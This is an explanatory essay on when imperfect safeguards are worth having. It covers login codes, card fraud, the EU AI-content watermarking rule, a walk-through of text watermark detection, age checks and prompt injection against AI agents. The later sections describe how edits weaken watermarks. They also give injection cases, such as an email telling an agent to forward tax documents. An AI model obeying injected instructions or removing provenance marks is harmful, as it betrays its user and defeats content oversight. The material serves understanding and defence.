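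In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The study was observational, so it can't show how many employers fall into each group. Employers have an incentive not to publish, because an audit with a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, while the fine for a violation is at most $1,500 (though each day can count as a separate violation).

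The New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the first two years. The comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

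### What audits do catch

The comptroller's review was an audit by an office that the city department neither chose nor paid. Like the repeat visits in Gujarat, it redid someone else's check and compared the results. New laws on audits of AI developers could require the same kind of second check.

Even lenient audits can remove the worst faults. None of the six card scanners certified the test shop until its database stopped accepting logins without a password and visitors could no longer browse its private folders. Rahaman and colleagues found neither fault in any of the 1,203 real shops they examined. The scans can't be the whole explanation, since shops have their own reasons to avoid such obvious mistakes and modern software often prevents them. But the pattern is what one would expect if routine scans stop gross failures and let subtler ones through.

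Audits also leave records. The Gujarat researchers could show that reports were false because the auditors had written down specific numbers for specific chimneys on known dates. When a shop fills in the card questionnaire, its bank gets a statement it can compare with what investigators find after a theft. The students had something to count only because New York required publication.

Better audits cost more, but perhaps not prohibitively. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of what factories spent on reducing pollution, and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

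## When is a weak safeguard better than none?

A weak safeguard is better than none if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost and any new harm it causes. Many weak safeguards pass this test. In the earlier example of a firm choosing between two safeguards, the weak one prevented losses worth twice its cost.

The best real-world evidence concerns login codes that websites text to customers. These codes have known flaws. A thief can trick a customer into handing over the code, or persuade the phone company to move her number to his phone.

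### How many attacks text codes stop

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined attempts between February and May 2018 to break into Google accounts with stolen passwords. When a sign-in looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google asks for further proof of identity. It uses a check involving the user's phone if it can, and a weaker one otherwise. The researchers, from Google and New York University, started from known attacks and used the login records to see which check Google had chosen and whether the attacker passed it.

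The study covered 300,000 checks shown to automated programs, 50,867 shown to phishers, who collect passwords in bulk through fake websites, and 453 shown to attackers targeting particular people. The table gives the share of checks that each group did not pass.

| Check | Automated | Bulk phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt to approve on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
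| Naming the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |

(The first and last figures in the bottom row rest on few cases, with margins of error of 16 and 20 percentage points.)

The researchers counted an attacker who gave up or asked for a different check as stopped. Phishers skipped 38% of the text codes they faced. Some of the automated programs probably only wanted to know whether a password worked and never tried to answer, so the 100% figure may overstate how well the codes work. The researchers could also study only the kinds of attacker that Google had found. But the comparison with having no safeguard is unusually clear, because without a check anyone with the right password would have got in.

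Text codes compare less well with stronger safeguards. Of every 1,000 bulk phishing attempts that reached this stage, about 40 got past a text code and about 10 got past a prompt. Security keys did better still. A key is a small device that checks which website it is connected to before it responds, so a fake site gets nothing useful from it. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), Google's own summary, reported that no user who relied only on keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study.

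However, a weak safeguard can prevent more harm than a strong one if far more people use it. Most people don't own a security key. Suppose 5% of a website's users would use one and 80% would accept text codes. Keys would stop at most 5% of phishing attacks, while codes would stop about 77% (96% of 80%).

In an experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when Google asked for it, which is why Google does not check every sign-in. Some of these users may not have looked hard for their phone, because they could skip the check after five seconds. Among users generally, more than 97% of those who were given a check soon got into their accounts.

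Text codes look weakest against targeted attackers, who got past them almost a quarter of the time. Thomas and Moscicki described criminals who charge about $750 to break into a chosen account, and estimated that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

### What regulators and banks now allow

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) still allow text codes, but they are the only method classed as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users of the risks, cover those risks in its own assessment and plan for when the codes are no longer acceptable. NIST keeps them because some government services for the public still need them.

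Thieves have more to gain from a bank account than from most email accounts, and some financial regulators have gone further. The United Arab Emirates told all licensed financial institutions to stop using texted or emailed codes by the end of March 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE banks to end SMS OTPs for online card payments* reports that some banks had already announced that they would stop texting codes for online card payments on 6 January. In July, Amal Al-Menshawi (2026) reported in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm that the central bank would make a bank compensate defrauded customers if it had relied on a code alone, which puts the cost of a weak check back on the bank that chose it.

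The Philippine central bank required larger banks and digital wallets to replace text codes for high-risk transfers by late June 2026 but let them keep the codes for low-risk ones, according to Fintech News Philippines. The Inquirer quoted a deputy governor, Elmore Capule, calling the replacements "very, very expensive" and the policy "a calibrated approach". Microsoft plans to stop letting administrators use text codes to sign in to Entra ID, its login service for organisations, from 1 February 2027, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is killing off SMS authentication codes* (2026).

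These rules fit the Google figures fairly well. The codes are good enough only when an attacker gains little from one successful attack.

### Where card fraud went after the chip

Google's figures cover a single spring, so they can't show how attackers adapt over several years. British card fraud figures can, at least roughly.

On 1 January 2005 British shops began asking customers to type a PIN instead of signing, and on 14 February 2006 this became compulsory in shops with the equipment, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* (APACS was the payment industry's trade body). The PIN made a stolen card harder to use, and a chip in the card made it harder to copy. But criminals could still copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in countries without chip readers, and online shops required neither the chip nor the PIN.

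The table combines industry figures from Electronic Payments International and PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011). Losses are in millions of pounds.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, phone and post | 150.8 | 183.2 | 212.7 | 290.5 | 328.4 | 266.4 | 226.9 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 144.3 | 169.8 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
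| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 89.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 44.4 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Identity theft | 36.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 34.1 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Total | 504.8 | 439.4 | 427.0 | 535.2 | 609.9 | 440.0 | 365.4 |

Fraud fell where the PIN protected the card. Losses on cards that thieves had found, stolen or taken from the post dropped from £187m in 2004 to £64m in 2008. Total fraud losses still rose by £105m over the same period, because losses from other kinds of fraud grew by more than these fell.

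Counterfeit fraud gives the best evidence that thieves adapted. It fell in 2005 and then rose by 75% over the next three years. Your Money reported the industry's explanation that criminals were stealing card details in Britain and making magnetic-stripe cards to use in countries that had not adopted the chip. The location of the losses supports this. Fraud abroad on British cards rose from £117m in 2006 to £208m in 2007, which accounts for more than four fifths of that year's increase in total fraud on British cards.

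The growth of remote fraud is weaker evidence, because it might have been just as large if British cards had never had chips. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* said fraudsters had more than made up for the lost business by going around the chip. But APACS noted that online shopping grew about sixfold between 2001 and 2008, while remote fraud grew a little more than threefold.

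The fall after 2008 is no easier to explain. Counterfeit losses dropped by 72% in two years, which the industry attributed to the spread of chip terminals abroad. If that is right, British banks got much of the chip's benefit only when other countries adopted it too. The industry credited 3-D Secure with the fall in remote fraud. According to Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets*, the trade body that published the figures said there was no single reason for the 2009 fall, and also mentioned better fraud detection and a special police unit. Nobody has a comparable group of British cards without the chip, so the figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

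They also leave out some losses. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* points out that the industry counted what banks and merchants lost, but not what customers lost when a bank refused a refund. Part of the recorded fall may therefore be losses shifted to customers. The banks did not publish how often they refused refunds.

Chip and PIN cost £1–2 billion, according to the same post. By a rough calculation, it took years to pay for itself. If losses from counterfeit, lost, stolen and intercepted cards had stayed at their 2004 level, they would have been about £0.8 billion higher in total from 2005 to 2010. By 2010 the saving was about £0.2 billion a year, so at that rate the system would have repaid £1 billion in 2011 and £2 billion around 2016. It may have paid for itself sooner, since fraud on the old cards might have kept growing, or later, since some of the saved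 losses reappeared as remote fraud.

### Adding a second layer

People often defend a weak safeguard by saying it is only one layer among several. This is a good argument if the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, and a company faces 1,000 attacks. The first lets 100 through. If the second fails independently, it stops 90 of those, and 10 attacks (1%) succeed. Now suppose that 80% of what defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second. Then 80 attacks (8%) succeed, even though each safeguard tested alone still stops 90%. In general,

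*share that succeeds = share that beats the first × share of those that also beat the second*

The second safeguard prevents 90 successful attacks in the independent case and only 20 in the other. If each successful attack costs the company $1,000, the safeguard saves $90,000 in the first case and $20,000 in the second, so at a price of $50,000 it is worth buying only in the first. In the second case, the company would do better with a safeguard that stopped only half of all attacks but failed independently of the first safeguard, since 5% of attacks would get through instead of 8%.

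A password and a text code are two layers of this kind, and one fake website can defeat both.

1. The victim types her password into the fake page.
2. The page immediately tries the password on the real site.
3. The real site sends the victim a code by text.
4. The fake page asks for the code and passes that on too.

The attackers in Google's study had already got past the password, so their success rate against text codes corresponds to the 80% in the invented example. The rate was close to zero for automated programs, 4% for bulk phishers and 24% for targeted attackers. The second layer therefore added a lot of protection in 2018, but these rates can rise as more criminals acquire the software for such pages. NIST tells organisations that use restricted methods to expect the risk to grow.

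### How a weak safeguard can do harm

A weak safeguard may do less good than expected because people may take more risks once they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in 1975, about American rules that required safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman compared actual deaths with a projection of the earlier trend and concluded that the rules had saved no lives overall. His figures over time suggested that fewer people inside cars had died but more pedestrians had, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and drove less carefully.

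Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber reworked Peltzman's model and showed that his result depended heavily on how he set it up. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states with different seat-belt laws and rates of belt use. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

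Drivers do seem to respond to some equipment. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and observers saw the drivers with anti-lock brakes taking corners more sharply. The results may differ from those for seat belts because a driver can feel better brakes every time he uses them, whereas a seat belt makes little difference until a crash. Good evidence shows that people sometimes take more risks when they have a safeguard, but the evidence that this usually cancels the benefit is poor. The evidence on computer security is thinner and consists largely of observational studies, such as Miller and Tucker's on encryption and data loss.

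A weak safeguard can also take money and attention away from a better one. At the Baghdad checkpoints, a soldier who trusted the useless wand had less reason to open the boot. British card fraud is a less certain example. The industry spent £1–2 billion on chip and PIN and comparatively little on remote fraud, which was already the largest category in 2004, but the Light Blue Touchpaper post attributes the difference to who bore the losses. Remote losses fell on many separate merchants, while losses at the till were more likely to fall on a few large banks. The banks might have spent no more on remote fraud without the chip. The evidence for this kind of harm is weak, because it consists of cases and models, and the cases don't show what the organisation would otherwise have done with the money.

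The third danger is that users can learn unsafe habits from a safeguard. NIST describes attackers who send one login request after another to a user's phone until she approves one to make them stop. To prevent this, NIST no longer accepts a method in which the user compares two codes and taps to approve, because people tap without comparing. She must now transfer the code between her phone and the login screen herself. Text codes may also get people used to typing a secret into any page that prompts for one.

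Attackers exploit such habits, but NIST gives no figures for how often they succeed. Google's results suggest that the damage was limited in 2018, when phone prompts let in 1% of bulk phishers and 10% of targeted attackers, including any who got in because a user approved a request by habit. The results can't show whether the same habits made people easier to deceive elsewhere.

### When the weak safeguard is worth having

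The conditions below come from the cases. A safeguard that fails one may still be worth having if it does very well on the others.

- **It stops most of the attacks its users face.** A text code suits an ordinary email account. It is a poor choice for a journalist or campaign worker whose account somebody would pay $750 to break into.
- **Anything better would cost too much or leave many people out.** This is the Philippine argument for keeping codes on low-risk transfers. It does not help a university that forces regular password changes, because dropping the rule would save money.
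- **It still pays after attackers have adapted.** In 2006 chip and PIN looked like a quick success, with total fraud down by 15%. Two years later the total was higher than before the change, and the saving from the chip depended on what other countries did.
- **It fails for different reasons from the safeguards already in place.** A text code adds a lot against a thief with a list of leaked passwords, and much less against one whose fake page asks for both.
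- **The people who rely on it know its limits and don't pay for its failures.** NIST requires the warning, and the Emirates' central bank requires the compensation. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms for 3-D Secure did the opposite by making customers responsible for every use of the password.
- **It does little damage of its own.** California's furniture test failed here, because it put flame retardants into millions of homes in return for very little protection from fire.

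## What happens when the law requires AI safeguards that can be defeated?

Large companies mostly install the safeguards the law requires, and these work best on people who don't try to get round them. The main example is the European Union's rule that AI output must carry a hidden mark. Since August 2026, the rule has led companies that had not used watermarks before to add them to text, although the experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice accepted that no single way of marking content is good enough.

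### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text that their AI systems generate, in a form that software can read and detect. Providers are organisations that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may also take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the current state of the art.

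This performance standard has no numerical threshold and depends on the technology available. A watermark that often fails on short passages can be lawful if nobody has a better one at a reasonable price. The same watermark could become unlawful a few years later if somebody invents a better one.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists output that the rule does not cover: source code, very short strings of characters and material that only other machines will read. Systems that merely help with standard editing, such as correcting grammar, are also exempt.

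The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems that were already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Avoiding that fine is a large benefit of having some form of marking, separate from any protection the marking provides.

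### Two layers, and one for text

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can rely on the measures in the code, while one that does not must convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate and may get more requests for information. The Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers.

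The code calls for at least two layers of marking on most content that can circulate online. The first is provenance metadata, a signed record attached to the file. The signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record, but converting the file or taking a screenshot can remove the record altogether. The second is a watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove.

Suppose an image's metadata survives half of the times the image is shared online, and its watermark survives 80%. If the failures are independent, at least one of the two survives 90% of the time.

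Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark, which is least reliable in text. The code still requires a watermark on any passage longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Because a text detector's results could mislead people, a provider may restrict access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better detectors exist.

Providers must check that their marks survive ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, and assess how well they resist deliberate attacks. But no recognised test exists yet, so each provider uses its own. Authorities can ask for the results and for access to the detector. Until they do, providers are in much the same position as the Gujarat factories that chose their own pollution auditors, except that providers can also audit themselves.

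Each company's watermark also needs its own detector. If someone checks a human-written passage with ten detectors and each wrongly flags 1% of human writing, the chance of at least one false match is nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal that shows which detector to use. Such a signal would avoid most of these extra checks.

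### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, but it is simpler to think of words. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a random number determines the choice. After "The soup was still", it might give "hot" and "warm" similar chances, and most readers would accept either.

A watermark hides a pattern in these choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. In simplified form, the method works like this.

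1. The model draws two candidates for the next word, using its usual probabilities. Both draws may produce the same word.
2. Software combines a secret key with the last few words of the text, and uses the result to label every possible next word a hit or a miss. Each word has an even chance of being a hit, and the labels change at every step.
3. If one candidate is a hit and the other a miss, the software chooses the hit. Otherwise it chooses between them at random.
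4. Later, a detector with the same key works out the labels again and counts the hits.

The labels don't favour any word in the long run, so a reader should notice nothing.

Words in an unmarked text match the key half the time by luck. In a marked text, two different candidates give a hit 75% of the time, because both miss only a quarter of the time. If the two draws produce the same word 60% of the time, the overall hit rate is

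*0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%*

In 100 unmarked words the detector should find about 50 hits, with a standard deviation of 5. In 100 marked words it should find about 60, a gap of two standard deviations. With 400 words the figures are 200 and 240, and the standard deviation is 10, so the gap is four. In general,

*gap in standard deviations = 0.2 × √(number of words)*

The detector's owner must also decide how many hits are enough to flag a text. The table shows what different choices would do.

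| Length | Hits needed to flag | Unmarked texts flagged | Marked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60 | 2.8% | 54% |
| 400 words | 220 | 2.6% | 98% |
| 400 words | 240 | About 1 in 25,000 | 52% |

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 words each, and 500 of them carry the mark. If it flags essays with at least 220 hits, it catches about 490 of the 500 but also flags roughly 250 of the others, so about a third of the accused students are innocent. If it requires 240 hits, it will probably accuse nobody wrongly, but it misses almost half of the marked essays. This is a good reason to be careful about who can use a text detector and what they do with the result.

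The mark is weaker where the model has little choice of words. If the two draws produce the same word 90% of the time, as they might in a list of facts, the hit rate is only 52.5%. The gap for 400 words falls to one standard deviation, and restoring it to four standard deviations would take 6,400 words.

Editing has a similar effect. If a person replaces half the words with her own, the hit rate falls to 55%, and it takes four times as much text to produce the same gap. Real detectors use more refined scores than a count of hits, so these numbers illustrate the problem and don't measure any company's product.

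### How Anthropic complied

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason for the watermark. The company applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. A user in Brazil therefore gets text marked under a European law, much as sofas across the United States once contained flame retardants because of a Californian one. Users cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

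The company says its own tests found that the watermark had no effect on the quality of Claude's writing. It also cites a Google test that applied the watermark to some responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Both companies have an interest in this result, but one would expect it from a method that changes only how the software makes a random choice.

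Claude attaches provenance metadata to pictures and other supported files. The metadata is in an open format called C2PA, which camera makers also use. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that there is no mark for audio or video because Claude doesn't generate either.

Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says a mark can be missing or lost when someone has paraphrased the text, edited it heavily or mixed it with other writing. The same can happen when a passage is too short or a file has lost its metadata in conversion. The page lists 19 models that watermark text, including several from before the August date, but six of the older ones may not do so reliably under some settings.

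Anyone can check a file's metadata with a free tool. The text detector is in private preview, open only to the expert groups that the code names and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance, so an ordinary reader can't use it to check a suspicious letter.

A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate a press release could put an AI mark on a person's work. Anthropic's answer is that light proofreading leaves little or no mark because most of the words are still the person's own. That is a fair answer for proofreading, but not for translation, where Claude chooses every word. The detector would not distinguish a press release that someone wrote in French and Claude translated from one that Claude wrote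 from scratch.

### What the law changed

Google added its watermark to text from the Gemini app in 2024, before any law required it. OpenAI had also developed a text watermark but decided not to release it. According to Search Engine Journal, a company survey had found that almost 30% of ChatGPT users would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked.

People don't always do what they tell a survey, but a company that expected to lose even a tenth of that number had a strong reason to wait. A rule that covers every provider weakens that reason, because users who dislike watermarks can no longer avoid them by switching to another big provider. Ozment and Schechter's models of internet security suggested that requiring a measure could get adoption started in cases like this, where nobody wants to go first. OpenAI has now signed the same code as its competitors.

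Marking was also far from universal among AI image generators. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used generators, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. The study is a useful starting point for judging the law, but it measured the share of generators, not of images, so a tool with a few thousand users counted the same as one with millions.

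The law's effect is clearest for text at Anthropic, which gives the law as its reason, and less clear for Google, which had already started. The signatures and announcements don't show how many marks survive once people share the content, or whether fewer people are deceived. To find out how many marks survive, someone would have to repeat the 2025 study after the December deadline, collect posts from social media and test how many still carry a mark that a detector can read.

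### Models that anyone can download

The largest gap concerns open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. *The EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) notes that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. A company that builds a product on such a model and sells it in the EU must therefore mark the output. But someone who runs the model at home controls the software that would add the mark, and can leave the mark out.

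The drafters of the code considered a stricter approach. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the model during training. After the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, asked for stronger requirements on these models. The final code only encourages developers to put watermarks in the model. It requires most providers to forbid customers from removing metadata, but those with open-source licences need only mention good practice in their documentation. The law firm Freshfields describes the final text as more tempered than the first draft in several respects.

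Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, object that the code relies on voluntary cooperation here, and that nobody can enforce compliance after a developer has released a model and others have modified it. I think the second point weakens the case for the stricter rule but doesn't defeat it. A built-in mark would do little against someone willing to modify the model, but it would still label the output of the many people who download a model and use it unchanged. Watermarks on commercial chatbots achieve roughly the same thing.

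The gap matters most when people interpret a missing mark. Suppose half of the images on a website are AI-made, and 40% of those still carry a readable mark. Of every 1,000 images, 200 have a readable mark, and 300 of the 800 without one are AI-made. A viewer who finds no mark should lower her estimate of the chance that an image is AI-made from 50% to about 38%. If she concludes that the image is real, the marking system has misled her. Phone companies have the same problem with unsigned calls.

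People who want to deceive others will also tend to choose tools that leave no mark, so a growing share of marked content will come from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

### The critics and the case for marking

Santos and Castellanos also point out that the law requires marks to be reliable and interoperable, while the Commission admits in its guidelines that no universal watermark detector exists, especially for text. They call detection unreliable and uneven across languages and faces. They criticise the exemption for private use, which excuses people from visibly labelling a deepfake (a realistic fake of a person or event) if they make it for purely personal reasons, though it doesn't affect the hidden mark. Many of the most harmful deepfakes are first made for personal reasons.

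Their strongest objection concerns fake intimate images. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture suffers much of the harm even if everyone knows the picture is fake, so a label does little for her, and better watermarking wouldn't change that.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To be adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards. If the provider learns that people are getting round its safeguards, it must take reasonable steps to correct this.

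This test is stricter than the marking rule. Under the marking rule, a provider must test its watermark against attacks and follow up well-founded reports that it falls short of the code, but can comply with a watermark that a determined person can remove. For intimate images, the provider must show that its safeguards reduce the harm itself. The difference makes sense because a fake nude can do much more damage than an unmarked holiday picture. The stricter test still takes into account how the provider released the system, and a developer can do much less about a model that people have already downloaded.

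The case for marking is that it helps with content nobody has altered. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) name online platforms, researchers, the media, rights holders and ordinary viewers among those who should benefit. For the groups that handle content professionally, much of the work is routine sorting. If 100,000 AI-made pictures reach a platform in a day and 60,000 still have a readable mark, the platform can label those automatically and spend its staff's time on the rest. Most people who post an AI picture of their dog have no reason to remove a mark, and many won't know it is there.

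It is uncertain whether platforms will do this, and much of the benefit depends on them. The code only encourages platform operators who sign it to preserve metadata. Anthropic says that watermarking, once installed, has a negligible effect on speed and none on price. By the earlier conditions for a useful weak safeguard, marking does well on cost and on unaltered content, but badly against anyone with a motive to remove it. I think it is still worth having, provided that platforms don't present unmarked content as authentic.

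### Age checks

A person who posts an AI picture usually has no reason to remove its mark, but a 14-year-old who wants a social media account has a strong reason to defeat an age check. Australia, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States now require or encourage such checks.

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. That is more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts.

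The figure shows that the platforms acted quickly, and on a scale they had not attempted before the law. But it covers only the accounts they found, not the ones they missed or the new ones children opened with a false age. A survey of children would be better evidence, although some would answer falsely.

Platforms can check a user's age against a passport, estimate it from a selfie or infer it from how the person uses the service. Estimates from photographs are quick and don't require a document, but are imprecise. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, one of the better programs was off by about three years on average.

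Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, so that estimates are off by about 3.2 years on average. The platform can choose how old a face must look to pass.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 14-year-olds who pass | 18-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31% | 31% |
| 20 | 7% | 69% |

Raising the bar keeps out most of the younger children, but more than two thirds of 18-year-olds then have to prove their age in another way. A platform that loses users at each extra step will prefer the lower bar, just as shops disliked the password step in 3-D Secure. The phrase "reasonable steps" leaves the platform some room to choose, and the regulator has to decide when a choice is too lenient. (Real programs may do better with teenagers than this example assumes, because NIST's average covers adults as well.)

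Since 25 July 2025, services in the United Kingdom that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks. The rule also applies to AI tools that can generate pornography, including some chatbots. The regulator, Ofcom, judges whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It has not set a numerical pass mark, and neither has the EU for watermarks.

Many people got round the British checks by using a VPN, a service that can make a British user appear to be in another country. Ofcom found that daily VPN use more than doubled after the checks began, then fell part of the way back. Adults who did not want to show a website their face or passport probably accounted for much of the increase, so it is a poor measure of how many children got past the checks. It does show how easily people can avoid a national rule if they are willing to install an app.

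American rules vary by state. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify age, which made similar laws in other states safer from legal challenge. California took a different approach to companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner. Since January 2026, operators of these chatbots have had to send users they know are minors a reminder to take a break at least once every three hours, and take measures to avoid showing them sexual images.

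That law is weak because its duties towards minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. It doesn't require operators to check ages, so an operator that never asks will know of fewer minors and have fewer duties. Some companies have gone further. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, and it lets adults who are placed in the teenage version prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

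## Why do AI developers release products with safeguards they call imperfect?

Some weaknesses in AI products have no known fix, so a developer must either release the product with an imperfect safeguard or hold it back. In their documents, developers also give cost as a reason for not building the strongest safeguard they could. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do.

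### Agents that read what strangers write

An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as sending an email or buying a train ticket. To do this it has to read material that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text placed in that material so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a user might ask her agent to summarise her unread emails, and one of them might contain an instruction to forward her tax documents to the sender.

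OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* on 22 December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The company wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the agent gave attackers more to target. It had built an AI attacker to look for weaknesses and was retraining the agent against whatever the attacker found. In one test, an agent that was supposed to write an out-of-office reply sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

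Other companies' products have the same problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Brave, which makes a competing browser, had warned in published research that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had explained the difficulty two weeks before OpenAI's post. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, compared the problem with an older attack on databases. A database can keep its commands separate from the text a customer types into a form, so a well-built website can stop the older attack completely. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to favour the real instructions, but this only makes it less likely to follow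 the false ones.

He concluded that developers might never fully prevent prompt injection and should reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it can do. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model. He also passed on the design rule that an agent reading somebody's text should have no more access than that person has. A stranger who emails a company can't open its files, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

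An invented example shows why limiting the damage can matter more than resisting the attack. Suppose an agent meets five malicious pages a year, obeys 1% of them and loses $2,000 each time. The user's expected yearly loss is

*5 × 1% × $2,000 = $100*

Training that halves the success rate of attacks reduces the expected loss to $50. A spending limit of $100 reduces it to $5, without making the agent any harder to fool. But with that limit the agent can't book a $600 flight, which may be what the user wanted the agent for.

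OpenAI had come to a similar view by March 2026. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argued that filtering out malicious text is not enough, because recognising a skilful deception is as hard as recognising a lie. ChatGPT therefore also checks whether an agent is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, and either asks the user first or blocks the transfer. The post said that a sufficiently intelligent model should resist manipulation better than a person would, but that this was "not always feasible or cost-effective". This directly says that cost matters, but the post doesn't name any safeguard that OpenAI rejected because of its price.

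OpenAI offers a stricter safeguard but leaves it off by default. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that turns off live web access, the agent and several other features that could leak data. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June, but says most users don't need it. The company also labels some features "Elevated Risk" because the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address their risks, and says users should decide whether to accept those risks.

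OpenAI says it made the setting optional because turning it on removes useful functions. A company that turned it on for everyone would presumably also lose customers to rivals whose agents could still browse, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

Governments have recommended more caution. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them. The agencies said organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. Reading a person's email and spending her money do not seem to fit that description. In August the NCSC urged organisations to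 limit agents' access, monitor them and be able to shut them down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

### Who pays when an agent is misled

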